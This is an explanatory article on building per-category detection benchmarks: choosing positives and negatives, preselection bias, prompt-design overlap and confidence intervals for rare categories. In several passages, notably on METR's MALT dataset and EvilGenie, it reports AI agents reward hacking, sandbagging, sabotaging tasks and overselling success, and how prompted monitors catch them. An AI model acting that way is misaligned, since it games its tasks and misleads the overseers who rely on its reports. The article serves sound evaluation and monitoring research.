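# Negative Sampling and Prompt-Design Overlap in Per-Category Detection Benchmarks

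## How a detection benchmark works, category by category

A detection benchmark is a set of labelled examples that developers use to measure how well a classifier recognises harmful or misaligned behaviour. The examples may be user messages, model replies or whole transcripts from an AI agent. Each label records whether a certain kind of behaviour is present. The developer runs the classifier on the examples, compares its answers with the labels, and summarises the errors in a few scores.

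Many detection benchmarks test a classifier on one category at a time, where a category is one kind of behaviour or content, such as encouragement of self-harm. Examples that belong to the category are its positives, and all others are its negatives. Some categories have only a few dozen known positives but thousands of available negatives, so the builder has to choose which negatives to include in the test. This is called negative sampling. Prompt-design overlap occurs when examples used to write the classifier's instructions also appear in the test. Both affect the reported scores, even if the classifier stays the same.

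### What is under test

Classifiers of this sort come in three main types. A trained classifier learns its task by adjusting its weights to fit labelled examples. OpenAI built its moderation system this way, as Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. It replaced the last layer of a GPT model with eight small output heads, one per category, so that every text gets eight separate scores. Meta's Llama Guard is also a trained classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a language model on three quarters of a collection of 13,997 labelled prompts with their responses. The model reads a list of categories and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and the codes of any categories violated. The probability of that first word serves as the score.

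A probe is much smaller. It reads the activations of another language model, which are the internal numbers that model computes as it processes a text. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a set of learned weights and averages the results into one number. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds almost no computation, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. Their work at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks contributed to probes that now run on the public versions of Gemini.

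A prompted classifier needs no training for the task. Someone writes a prompt that describes the category, appends the text in question, and gives both to a general language model to answer. Kramár and colleagues define the classifier as a pair, a prompt plus a language model, so changing either one makes a different classifier. The prompt can be long. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of 8,600 coding sessions, used a separate rubric for each behaviour, with a definition, a step-by-step procedure, worked examples and an output format. For each session, the judging model marked whether the behaviour was present, whether it was a close call, and whether it was severe.

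The types overlap somewhat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models that OpenAI trained to label content under any written policy the user supplies. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. A category with 40 known positives has too few labels for that, which is much of the reason prompted classifiers are attractive there.

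A benchmark can treat all three types alike, since each takes an example and returns a verdict or a score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models, fine-tuned or prompted, with roughly a million times less computation, though the largest prompted models ranked the examples best. To get a score from a prompted model, the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes.

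### One collection, many yes/no tests

Benchmarks report a separate score for each category mostly because performance is so uneven. On OpenAI's public test data, Markov and colleagues reported scores from 0.97 for sexual content down to 0.61 for graphic violence (the measure is average precision, explained below, where 1 is perfect). A customer who cares about graphic violence learns little from the mean of the two. Separate scores also help with finding and fixing problems. When the same team audited its human annotators, it used per-category results to identify which category's instructions people were misapplying.

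A benchmark can instead require every label to be right at once. In one internal test, OpenAI counted a text as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy supplied, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts. This test is demanding, but its score doesn't show which policy caused the failures.

Per-category tests usually draw on one large collection in which an example can carry several labels. For example, METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. The behaviours that arose without prompting include 103 examples of reward hacking (getting round the constraints of a task instead of solving it), 32 of giving up with ample resources left, 15 of models reasoning about elements of the task, and 34 of other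 kinds. These counts can't be added to get a number of transcripts, because one run can have more than one label.

To turn such a collection into tests, the builder asks one yes/no question per category and sorts the examples into positives and negatives separately for each question. For "does the agent give up early?", the 32 runs with that label are the positives. A run in which the agent cheats but carries on to the end is a negative for this question and a positive for the one about reward hacking. A run with both labels is a positive in both tests. An example is therefore negative only with respect to a particular question, and a negative example isn't necessarily harmless.

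Inan and colleagues name two ways of choosing the negatives for a category's test. In their "1-vs-all" set-up, everything outside the category is a negative, including content that is harmful in some other way. In "1-vs-benign", only harmless examples are negatives, and the other harmful categories are dropped. Their full collection contains 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm and 7,228 safe ones. If all of it were used, the self-harm test would have 13,908 negatives under 1-vs-all and 7,228 under 1-vs-benign. Inan and colleagues also change what they ask the classifier, including only the tested category in Llama Guard's instructions for a 1-vs-all test. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents an image classifier, also counts all other classes as negatives in its per-class tests, and explicitly warns that the resulting false positive rate is not the model's false positive rate on safe images.

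### A running example

Suppose a developer tests a prompted classifier that detects encouragement of self-harm. The collection contains 40 positives, and the classifier flags 36 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of negatives. In real traffic, 1 conversation in 1,000 belongs to the category.

The example is invented, but its numbers are plausible. METR found that the best prompted monitors caught around 80% to 90% of bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of benign ones. The behavior a monitor looks for can also be rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might be undermining users' grasp of reality, their values or their control over their actions. The most common severe form, a potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Self-harm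 appeared in 0.04% of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled. Some categories are more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of overselling success in 1.8% of sessions and of weakening oversight in 1.9%.

If the developer now adds 40 negatives to the 40 positives, the share of positives, or prevalence, is 50% in the test but 0.1% in traffic. A sample in which positives are deliberately more common than in real life is called an enriched sample. Balanced tests like this one are common. McKenzie and colleagues used them, and so did Hu in *Safety-Flag*, a 2026 benchmark that recasts seven older safety datasets as flag/do-not-flag questions. Hu included harmless items because a test with only harmful ones rewards a model that flags everything.

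The results fit in a two-by-two table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 36 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Negatives | 2 (false positives) | 38 (true negatives) | 40 |
| Total | 38 | 42 | 80 |

Four scores follow from it.

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the classifier flags: 36/40 = 0.90.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags: 2/40 = 0.05.
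- Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are positive: 36/38 ≈ 0.947.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.947 × 0.90 / (0.947 + 0.90) ≈ 0.923.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of only 0.18, although the ordinary mean of the two is 0.55.

Recall uses only the top row of the table, and the false positive rate uses only the row below it. Precision uses a number from each row, so precision and F1 depend on how many negatives the builder included for each positive. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, and Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, both derive this dependence.

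Separate error rates for harmful and benign items show which kind of mistake a model tends to make, but overall accuracy does not. Among the models Hu tested, Llama-3.1-8B had an overall accuracy of 54%, missing 8% of harmful items and flagging 85% of benign ones. OLMo-2-7B had an overall accuracy of 68%, missing 54% of harmful items and flagging 10% of benign ones.

### Scores that depend on a threshold, and scores that do not

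The table above assumes that each example is either flagged or not. Many classifiers output a score instead, and someone has to set the threshold above which an example counts as flagged. For example, a classifier might score three positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negatives at 0.6 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three positives and one of the two negatives. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false positive without reducing recall, while lowering it to 0.3 catches every positive but still gives one false positive. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, with the most weight on false positives on ordinary benign text.

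AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a classifier's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counted as half. The five examples make six positive-negative pairs, and the positive scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

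Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall reached as the threshold is lowered. In the five examples, recall rises each time the threshold reaches another positive. Precision is 1/1 at 0.9, 2/2 at 0.7, and 3/4 at 0.4, where the negative at 0.6 is also counted. The mean is about 0.92. Papers often report this quantity, or a close variant, as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

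A detector can have a high AUROC but poor recall at a strict threshold. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. At a 1% false positive rate on the test datasets, however, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. Many authors therefore also report recall at a fixed false positive rate.

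Some prompted classifiers return only yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust. Inan and colleagues could not compute average precision for GPT-4 because it gave them no probabilities, so they used precision, recall and F1 instead. An AUROC can still be calculated from yes/no answers, but it loses most of the information it would carry with scores. In the running example, a random positive is flagged and a random negative is not in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of pairs. In another 14%, both get the same answer and the pair counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.855 + 0.14/2 = 0.925.

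Per-category scores can be combined with a macro average, which is their plain mean, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Suppose the classifier catches 36 of 40 positives for self-harm and 480 of 960 for a more common category. The macro average of recall is (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.70, with the 40 self-harm examples carrying half the weight. Pooling all 1,000 positives would instead give a recall of 0.516.

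### What the builder has to choose

None of these formulas settles which examples go into the table. The builder settles that, and three choices matter most.

One choice is which positives to include. The 40 in the running example could have come from a keyword search, a user report, an earlier classifier, or a model told to produce the behaviour. METR's collection has 1,505 runs of this last kind, far more than it has natural ones.

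The builder also chooses which negatives to include, and how many. The builder draws them from a larger collection, the negative pool. The sampling ratio gives the number of positives to negatives, so it is 1:1 for the table above and would be 1:10 with 400 negatives. Negatives can also be very different kinds of material. Kramár and colleagues list separate false positive rates for benign text unrelated to cyberattacks, hard negatives (those that resemble the positives), and long stretches of random traffic.

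The builder's remaining choice is whether to test on examples the prompt's author has already seen. People rarely write a good prompt without looking at examples, and a rubric may include some as worked examples. The design set is all the labelled examples that influenced the prompt, the category definition, the choice of model or the threshold. If the self-harm prompt's author had read 10 of the 40 positives while drafting it, the builder would have to decide whether to test on all 40 or only the other 30.

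## Finding enough positives for a rare category

The simplest way to find the running example's 40 positives would be to label random conversations. If 1 conversation in 1,000 belongs to the category, that would take about 40,000 labels, or more than 330 hours at 30 seconds each. Some categories are even rarer. At the rates Markov and colleagues observed in user prompts, finding 40 examples of self-harm (0.04%) would take about 100,000 labels, and finding 40 hateful threats (0.017%) would take about 235,000.

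Builders therefore look for positives where they expect to find them. This saves a lot of labelling, but it gives up the main advantage of a random sample, that every positive has the same chance of entering the test. Suppose that 60% of real positives encourage self-harm outright and 40% only hint at it, and that the classifier catches 90% of the outright cases and 50% of the hints. Its recall on real traffic is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the builder's search finds only outright cases, the measured recall will be 0.90.

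### Keywords and complaints

A keyword search finds positives that use the expected words and misses those that rely on slang, euphemism or hints. The resulting bias can be hard to foresee. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) give the example that news about contraception containing the seemingly precise term "birth control" leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives. The builder can't easily correct for this bias without knowing which positives the search missed.

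Silcock and Löwe tested how a skewed set of positives affects a classifier. Their category was hate speech against religious groups, which made up about 1.3% of a collection of social media comments. They started with 50 positives that all targeted Muslims, added 1,000 more labelled comments over ten rounds, and retrained a small language model each time. When they chose the additional comments at random, the final classifier caught 49% of the hate speech against Muslims but only 17% of that against other religions. When they chose the comments least like those already labelled, it caught 53% and 55%, respectively. The two classifiers' F1 scores, 0.13 and 0.16, barely reflect this difference.

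The bias was much milder when the same experiment was run on news articles. Every strategy except random sampling recovered 86% to 91% of a topic missing from the starting set. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the bias persists where the classifier already separates the category poorly, though two datasets are too few to confirm this. Their experiments concern training data, but a test set can be skewed in the same way. A test set containing only anti-Muslim positives would have given the first classifier a recall of 49% and would not have revealed the 17%.

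Builders can also review cases that already look wrong, such as user complaints or agent runs with suspiciously good results. These cases are real and a high share of them are positives, but they leave out harm that nobody noticed or wanted to report. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), the prevalence of violating content at Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, and some users don't report content they went looking for.

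Some behaviours are also difficult for untrained readers to see. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked 94 adults to rate chatbot replies to people in distress. Two clinically trained annotators agreed on 30 instances in which a reply reinforced the user's view of events, for example by siding with the user's moral judgement of someone else. The raters, by majority vote, caught 18 of them. A test set built from complaints would probably lack many cases like the other 12. If the missing cases are also hard for the classifier, its measured recall will be too high. But if the complaints are about content that got past an existing filter, that content is harder than average for the filter, and the filter's measured recall will be too low.

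### Preselection by a model

Many builders now have a classifier or language model score the whole collection and then label only the examples with high scores. This can find positives that contain no obvious keyword. But human labelers never see positives that the model scores low.

The problem is worst when the preselecting model resembles the classifier under test. In the extreme case, they are the same model with the same prompt and threshold. The classifier has then already flagged every positive in the test, so its measured recall is 100% no matter how many positives it misses in traffic.

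A preselector that is only similar to the classifier under test produces a smaller version of this error. In a hypothetical set of 100 real positives, the preselector finds 70. The classifier catches 63 of those 70 but only 7 of the 30 that the preselector missed, so its true recall is 70%. The builder can sample only from the 70. If the builder takes 40 of them and the classifier catches 36, measured recall is 90%. If the two models' errors were independent, the classifier would catch the same share of both groups, and preselection would not bias measured recall.

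Language models' errors are often far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so using a good preselector from another company doesn't guarantee independence. These percentages don't carry over directly to detection, because two models that both get a yes/no question wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure for detection is how often both models miss the same positives.

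The difficulty also arises outside text. *OpenVeil* (2026), which presents a tool for finding people in video, has a test set of 172 boxes, 168 of them proposed by one of the detectors in its pipeline. The paper acknowledges that the test set can't contain a person whom both the pipeline and the human reviewer missed. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), on finding benchmark questions in training data, likewise estimates recall only over the pairs its candidate search found.

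One check is to label a random sample of the records the preselector rejected. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, used a language model to screen 2,245 records. Two people then read all 178 records the model kept and 207 of the 2,067 it excluded. They judged 115 records relevant, and the model had kept 114 of these, which the review reports as 99.1% recall. But the readers saw only a tenth of the excluded records, so the one relevant record they found there represents about ten, and recall is about 114/124, or 92%. This estimate is uncertain, because one relevant record in 207 is compatible with about 2 to 55 among all the excluded records, which would put recall between roughly 67% and 98%.

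Testing the preselector on known positives gives weaker evidence. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) chose a screening model partly because it found all 12 conversations in a set of known examples. Finding 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true recall as low as 76%, the lower end of the 95% interval. It is also little evidence that the model can find kinds of positives that nobody had found yet.

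Chi and colleagues used a more cautious design to compare two language-model judges, Qwen and Claude, with their trained annotators. To get enough replies with low and high levels of endorsement, they selected replies using only Qwen's scores. On endorsement, the two judges agreed about equally well with the annotators (weighted kappa 0.63 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Qwen therefore had no visible advantage, although 60 replies are too few to rule out a modest one.

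### Four rounds of preselection for antisemitic posts

Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, combined several of these methods to measure 26 categories of antisemitism in Facebook and Telegram posts around the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. Keywords about Jewish people, Israel and Zionism gave them 125,718 posts, but they caution that this set would miss antisemitic posts without any of those words.

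Because a random sample would have left many categories almost empty, the researchers first gave a language model their codebook and had it suggest labels for 10,000 posts. From these they drew 100 posts per platform, half at random and half balanced across the suggested categories, and an expert labelled them by hand. They then repeated the process with some of the expert's examples added to the prompt, which can also create overlap between the prompt and the test set. The four rounds, each using a different language model, produced 803 labelled posts.

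The random half can include posts that the models overlooked, and changing models makes the result less dependent on what any one model misses. But the random half adds few positives for the rarest categories. If a category has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, about 400 random posts would contain about 0.4 positives on average, so nearly all of its positives must come from the models' suggestions. Even with this effort, seven categories ended up with between one and six positives, and the death wishes category had none.

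### DelusionEval and the effect of choosing clear cases

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) starts from 391,562 messages between chatbots and 18 people who reported psychological harm from using them. It tests whether chatbots display 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm. Although it evaluates chatbots rather than classifiers, building it also required finding enough examples of each behaviour.

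They cut the conversations into overlapping windows of 20 messages and calculated how often each behaviour appeared in each window. For each behaviour they kept windows above the 90th percentile, lowering the threshold five points at a time when too few qualified. GPT-5.1 then rated the candidates, favouring windows that were coherent, understandable on their own and clear examples of the behaviour. Eight researchers reviewed the candidates by hand until they had 50 windows for a behaviour or ran out. Seven behaviours reached 50, but facilitating self-harm had only 21 and discouraging violence only 20.

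Moore and colleagues test a chatbot by replaying each history up to a user message and having the chatbot write the next reply, which GPT-5.1 then judges. GPT-4o showed delusion-linked behaviour in 50.3% of its replies in this test. The behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the replies in the original transcripts, although GPT-4o had written most of those too.

Moore and colleagues expected a gap between the original and new replies because they had selected harmful conversations. A chatbot's replies vary from one run to the next. If it endorses a delusion half the time in some situation, and a researcher keeps only the conversations in which it did, the behaviour will appear in 100% of the original replies and about 50% of new ones, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

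Selection may not account for the whole gap. The replay lacked the original system prompts and any memory of other conversations, and may have used a different version of GPT-4o. The gap also varies by behaviour. Moore and colleagues also selected windows for discouraging self-harm, but on that behaviour the replay scored 30.0% and the originals 28.0%.

The same effect can occur in a detection benchmark. If a builder chooses positives because a classifier scored them highly, then reuses those scores as the test result, scores that were high by luck inflate the result. Running the classifier again removes that inflation, but the chosen examples are still clearer than average. GPT-5.1 rated the DelusionEval windows as clear cases, so a detector tested on them would probably have higher recall than on subtle cases, especially if the detector were GPT-5.1 itself.

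### Generated and elicited positives

When a collection contains too few positives, a builder can make some. For self-harm, Markov and colleagues filled in templates for GPT-3 that specified the narrator, the type of text, the writing level and a word to include. The templates also banned the phrase "self-harm". For rare subcategories, they gave the model existing positives as examples and asked for more. Builders can also instruct an AI agent to misbehave, as METR did for some of its transcripts.

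Generated positives cover only what the prompt's author thought of and the generating model will produce. They tend to miss unfamiliar forms of the behaviour, and they may be unusually explicit because the prompt asked for it. Both problems would raise measured recall. Labelling errors can lower it. If a builder labels every output of a "write something harmful" prompt as positive, some of those outputs will be harmless, and a classifier that correctly doesn't flag them will be scored as missing positives.

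Markov and colleagues' training experiments suggest how much generated text can differ from real traffic. A model trained on public data had an average precision of 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this only to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.621. The synthetic examples were meant to repair known weaknesses rather than imitate traffic, so this is indirect evidence about generated test sets, but it suggests that recall on generated text may not match recall in use.

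### From active learning to known sampling probabilities

The same 2022 paper describes how OpenAI used active learning to search production traffic for rare categories. The team scored a large random sample with the latest moderation model, then selected some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. After people labelled these texts, the team retrained the model and repeated the process.

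Compared with random sampling, this raised the share of self-harm examples from 0.09% to 1.85%, so a batch of 2,000 texts would contain about 37 instead of 2. Across the eight categories, the improvement was 10- to 22-fold. The sample was collected for training, where skewed data can be useful. If used as a test set, it would over-represent texts with high or uncertain model scores.

Researchers have since found a weakness in the uncertainty rule and a way to correct for skewed sampling. In Silcock and Löwe's hate speech experiment, choosing comments with scores near 0.5 gave the worst result, and the final classifier caught 2% of the hate speech against the omitted religions. The classifier had scored that hate speech as clearly outside the category, so the rule seldom selected it.

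Dobi and colleagues use model scores to decide how likely an item is to be sampled, but never to exclude it. At Pinterest, an item's sampling weight is its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even low-scoring items some chance of selection. Because the sampling probabilities are known, the team can weight each sampled item by the inverse of its probability to get an unbiased estimate of prevalence across the platform. In production, this sampling method found 6 to 11 times as many positives as sampling by views alone. The team also uses it to draw samples for checking their labelling model's recall.

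The correction can change recall a lot. Suppose that 38 of the 40 positives come from a high-scoring group sampled at a rate of 1 in 10, and the other 2 come from a low-scoring group sampled at 1 in 100. The classifier catches 36 of the 38 and neither of the 2, so unweighted recall is 36/40, or 90%. After weighting, the 38 represent 380 positives and the 2 represent 200, so recall drops to 360/580, or 62%.

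Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The builder's 40 positives have an effective sample size of about 14. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the confidence intervals by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as they were with moderate use.

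### What 40 positives can establish

Even an unbiased set of 40 positives leaves considerable uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. For 36 of 40, the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, runs from about 77% to 96%. With p for the observed recall, n for the number of positives and z = 1.96, its formula is

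(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 81% to 99%. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and a known true value. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a classifier catches all 40 positives, the familiar formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while Wilson's gives 91% to 100%.

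Bowyer and colleagues also found that the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data, gave intervals that were too narrow. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian calculation. If we start by assuming that all values of recall are equally likely, the Bayesian interval for 36 of 40 is also about 77% to 96%.

An interval this wide makes it hard to compare classifiers. A rival that catches 32 of 40 positives has an interval of 65% to 90%, which overlaps heavily with the first. A paired analysis of the same 40 examples can detect smaller differences because it accounts for which positives each classifier caught. To estimate a recall near 90% to within about 5 points, the builder would need around 140 positives, which would take about 140,000 randomly sampled, labeled examples at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

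The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that the 40 positives are a random sample of all positives. In the earlier example of a similar preselector, true recall was 70%, below the interval around the measured 90%. Collecting more positives with the same preselector would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

### Several positives from one conversation

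All these calculations treat the positives as independent, but four messages from one conversation share a user, a topic and a way of speaking, so a classifier that catches one will probably catch the others. The fourth message therefore adds much less information than a message from a new conversation would.

The effective sample size is approximately the number of examples divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examples per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If the 40 positives come from 10 conversations with four each, and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 40/2.5 = 16 independent positives. The interval around 90% then widens to roughly 67% to 98%.

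DelusionEval shows how strongly real cases can cluster by person. Its 50 windows of romantic interest come from 6 people, and its 28 windows of facilitating violence come from 4. Moore and colleagues accounted for this by resampling participants first, then conversations within each participant. GPT-4o facilitated harm 6.2 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4, but with only 8 participants in the comparison, the interval ran from 0 to 15.2.

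In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, the usual correction to the standard error still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage throughout. Chi and colleagues report 18 out of 30, with a Wilson interval of 42% to 75%, but several of the 30 instances can come from the same reply, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

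### Very small categories in a macro average

In Wiedemann and Wehrend's results, the macro-averaged F1 over the 25 categories with any positives is about 0.47. The seven categories with six or fewer positives contain 31 of the 488 positive labels, about 6%, but have 28% of the weight in that average.

One category, blaming Jews for antisemitism, has a single positive, which the model missed, so its F1 is 0. The Wilson interval for its recall, 0 out of 1, runs from 0% to 79%. If the model had caught that post and flagged nothing else in the category, the category's F1 would have been 1 and the macro average would have risen by 4 percentage points. Catching one more post in the largest category, on Jewish power and conspiracies, would have raised the macro average by about 0.02 percentage points.

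## Where the negatives come from

Negatives are usually plentiful. Nearly all of the 40,000 random conversations needed to find the running example's 40 positives would be negatives. The builder could put all of them in the test, but someone would have to check that each one is a negative, and the developer would have to run the classifier on all of them after every change to the prompt. Both tasks take longer when the examples are long agent transcripts and the classifier is a large language model.

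Extra negatives also bring diminishing returns. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5% with 40 negatives, from 3.3% to 7.6% with 400, and from 4.4% to 5.7% with 4,000. A few hundred or a few thousand are enough for most purposes, so the builder draws that many from a larger pool. The choice of pool can move the false positive rate outside even the widest of these intervals.

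### Five kinds of pool

| Negative pool | Example for the self-harm category | What the false positive rate on it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Checked benign examples | Conversations in which a reviewer found nothing harmful | How often the classifier flags clearly harmless material |
| Positives of other categories | Hate speech, encouragement of violence | How well the classifier tells this harm from other harms |
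| Ordinary traffic | Random conversations from the product | How many false alarms to expect in use |
| Hard negatives | A supportive reply to someone who mentions self-harm | Whether the classifier copes with close resemblance |
| Another dataset, or artificial examples | Trivia questions from a public collection, replies paired with the wrong conversation | How well the classifier separates two sources, which may have little to do with self-harm |

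The pools overlap. Ordinary traffic is mostly benign, but it also contains some hard negatives and some examples of other harms.

A classifier's false positive rate depends on the pool of negatives it is measured on. If the pool mixes several kinds of conversation, the rate is the average of the rates for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the pool. Suppose the classifier in the running example flags 1% of everyday conversations and 41% of supportive conversations about self-harm. On a pool with nine everyday conversations for every supportive one, its false positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%.

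AUROC works the same way as long as the positives stay the same. If AUROC is 0.99 against everyday conversations and 0.80 against supportive ones, then against a mixture of 90% everyday and 10% supportive conversations it is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971. Recall at a fixed false positive rate also depends on the negative pool, because a harder pool requires a higher threshold.

Real classifiers' false positive rates vary in this way even among pools of harmless prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports results for one classifier, HERALD, on seven sets of benign prompts. The version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly flagged 5.3% of the general instructions in the Alpaca dataset and none of the prompts about code or school mathematics. Its average false positive rate over the seven sets was 1.2%. A benchmark builder who had drawn negatives only from the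 coding set would have reported a rate of zero.

The pool of negatives can also affect results when two teams look for the same behaviour. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming problems, found that GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of the hacks. METR had reported the same miss rate on its own tasks, but a false positive rate of 4.6%. *EvilGenie* suggests that METR's tasks are more complex, which would make honest runs harder to recognise. The two teams' setups differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

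### Benign runs and other behaviours in MALT

METR built the MALT dataset to check the language-model monitors it uses in its evaluations. Its transcripts cover 403 tasks and 21 models. To find reward hacking, the team looked for anomalous scores in existing runs, searched for keywords such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and used some automated classification. People reviewed every reward-hacking run before it went into the dataset.

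The team also looked for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, but found none, except possibly in some runs where models gave up early. It therefore produced the 1,505 prompted runs by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet system prompts with instructions such as to sabotage tasks, refuse them, solve them only in part or imitate a weaker model. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit those mentions out. The reasoning from benign runs went through the same editing step so that the editing itself would not distinguish the positives.

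The negatives include 1,014 runs that contractors and staff reviewed and confirmed were benign. Another 8,229 runs are presumed negatives, with an estimated label error rate of 6%. METR left these presumed negatives out of its monitoring results.

The monitors were prompted language models. METR split each transcript into chunks, repeated the first five messages in every chunk so the monitor would know the task, and asked it for a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors had a recall of 0.87 for reward hacking and 0.78 for sandbagging.

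METR's reward-hacking scores come from a test in the style of Llama Guard's 1-vs-benign setup. According to METR's table of counts, 98 runs have a reward-hacking label (the total of 103 counts five runs twice because they have two such labels). The test compares these 98 runs with the 1,014 reviewed benign runs and leaves out the 1,578 reviewed runs that show only other behaviours.

METR says it mainly wants to know whether monitors can tell runs with some concerning behaviour from entirely benign ones, and cares less about telling the behaviours apart. This makes sense when a person reads every flagged run, because a reviewer who expects reward hacking and finds sabotage hasn't wasted their time. It makes less sense if researchers use the monitor's output to count how often each behaviour occurs, because every sabotage run that the monitor mistakes for reward hacking inflates the reward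 hacking count.

An appendix covers the harder version, which adds the other behaviours back as negatives. METR writes that performance then "drops by some fraction, especially for reward hacking". Monitors asked about reward hacking also tended to flag sandbagging-like runs, and vice versa. METR thinks an unspecific prompt quite likely caused this, and that better prompting could reduce it.

Because the omitted runs outnumber the benign ones, even moderate confusion between categories would substantially raise the false positive rate. At a 5% false positive rate, a monitor flags about 51 of the 1,014 benign runs. If it also flagged 20% of the 1,578 omitted runs (a hypothetical figure), that would add about 316 false positives and raise the rate on the combined pool to 14%.

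### Healthy controls in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same choice when evaluating diagnostic tests. It is easiest to compare people known to have a disease with healthy volunteers, but doctors use the test on people with symptoms, many of whom have a similar illness instead. Healthy volunteers are like checked benign examples, and patients with similar illnesses are like hard negatives.

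Researchers often measure the effect with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the test flags a positive divided by the odds that it flags a negative. For the running example, it is (0.90/0.10) / (0.05/0.95) = 171. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the odds ratio in studies with a certain design flaw divided by the odds ratio in studies without it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a value above 1 means the flawed studies overestimate accuracy. The measure can miss a flaw that raises both recall and the false positive rate, because the two effects may cancel out.

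The same article cites two large reviews that estimated these ratios. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) looked at 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Those that compared patients with a separate control group had an odds ratio 3.0 times as high as those that used a normal clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). Rutjes and colleagues (2006) looked at 487 studies and estimated a ratio of 4.9 for designs with severe cases and healthy controls. Only five studies had such a design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so this estimate is weak evidence by itself.

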